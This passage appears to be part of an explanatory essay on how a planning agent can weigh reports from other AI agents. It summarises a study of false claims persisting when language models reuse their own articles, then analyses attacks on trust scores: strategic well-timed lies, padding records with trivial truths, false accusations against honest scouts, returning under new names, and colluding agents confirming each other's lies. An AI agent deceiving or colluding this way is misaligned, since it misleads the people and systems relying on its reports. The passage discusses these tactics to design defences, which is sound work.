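A group can stop asserting a false claim and still keep it in circulation. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had language models write short news articles from a mixture of true and false accounts over five rounds. After the second round, some writers received the previous round's articles among their sources, while others received outside accounts instead. The study covered 12 facts and four models.

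Reusing the models' own articles raised the number of final articles that contained the complete false claim from 85 to 92 out of 96, but lowered the number that endorsed it from 22 to 14. The writers more often attributed the claim to somebody else or left it unresolved. For example, the false accounts placed a NASA briefing in Houston, although it was held in Washington. With reuse, all eight final articles about the briefing mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and none endorsed it.

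The effect varied between models, and Kimi K2.6 accounted for six of the seven additional articles. The false claim was also very common without reuse, which left little room for an increase. Six of the twelve items in every writer's input repeated it, and only two gave the correct account.

Liu then replaced the false detail in some of the earlier articles with a vague phrase such as "one location". This hardly changed what the next writers produced. In one of two runs on the main set of facts, the unrejected claim appeared in 35 of 48 articles before the edit and 36 after. The detail kept coming back because the outside accounts still contained it.

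The experiment doesn't show what happens after a correction, because true and false accounts kept arriving until the end. In the planner's case, it most closely resembles a group that edits one summary but leaves the scout's original message in everyone's inbox. The next reader also still gets the claim from a summary that includes "some reports describe the bridge as open". A withdrawal should therefore cover mentions that attribute the claim to a report, or at least add that the report is no longer supported.

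### Good records that cost nothing

A sender can inflate its record with true but trivial reports, like the fifty messages about a blue sky. The planner can reduce this by giving a true report credit only for what it adds. If the planner was already 98% sure of each of the fifty, it could count each as 0.02 of a true report. Together they then count as one, and a single lie lowers the sender's estimated reliability to 0.5 instead of 0.96. The drawback is that honest agents with predictable reports, such as a gauge that reports normal pressure all day, would take a long time to earn trust.

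A sender can also tell one well-timed lie for every nine useful truths and keep an average near 0.9. The planner could let trust recover more slowly after each lapse, but an honest sensor with a 10% error rate has a similar record and would lose trust too. When a single lie would do great harm, it is safer to require a second source, however good the sender's record is, and accept the delay.

### Accusing an honest sender

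An attacker can weaken a group by getting reliable members expelled, without sending a false report about the world. If five independent scouts are each right 86% of the time, their majority is right 97.8% of the time. If an attacker persuades the group to expel two of them, the majority of the remaining three is right only 94.7% of the time, so the error rate rises from 2.2% to 5.3%.

Re-evaluation makes a false accusation more damaging. A group that discounts only future messages would lose the accused scout's later reports, while a group that also re-evaluates past messages would stop relying on what the scout sent last week. Honest members can cause the same loss by mistake, as the many false accusations in Nik Khah's reporter game suggest.

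The group can require evidence that each member can check, such as the depot's log, and mark the accused agent's reports as unsettled until someone has checked that evidence. It can also lower trust in agents whose accusations prove false. These rules give a real liar more time, and the penalty for false accusations may stop an honest agent from reporting a suspicion it can't yet prove.

### New names, accomplices and shared mistakes

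A discredited scout can return under another name. If the planner starts every newcomer at 0.5 and the scout's own estimate has fallen to 0.17, the scout gains trust by changing names. The planner can remove this incentive by starting newcomers at 0.17 or lower, but it will then ignore good new scouts until they have built a record. It could also charge for registration or require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer, but either makes it harder for honest agents without money or contacts to join. In Mittal's terms, if agents can keep changing names, they can't lose more by overclaiming than they gain.

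Colluding agents can confirm each other's lies, which works especially well when the group trusts agents more for agreeing, as DySCo partly does. The planner can instead raise trust only after a check against observation, or on the word of agents it has checked itself, but it will then need more checks and learn less from second-hand reports. For agents that certify others, Mittal suggests publishing tests that anyone can repeat and taking a deposit that the certifier loses if it inflated a result. Collusion would still benefit the agents involved until callers had seen enough results of their own.

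Similar models can also make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose three agents are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. Now suppose that they all fail on the same 10% of questions because they learned from similar data, and that their other errors are independent. The majority is then right only 89% of the time, and adding more such agents cannot raise this above 90%.

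Trust scores don't help here, because every copy has the same record. Trimming doesn't help either, because the wrong answer is in the middle of the range. The group could add models from other developers, but these may be less accurate. The group would also have to test whether their errors differ. It could also send a drone to look at the bridge. If the drone is right 95% of the time, its report is more reliable than the vote of a hundred copies, but the planner has to wait half an hour for it.
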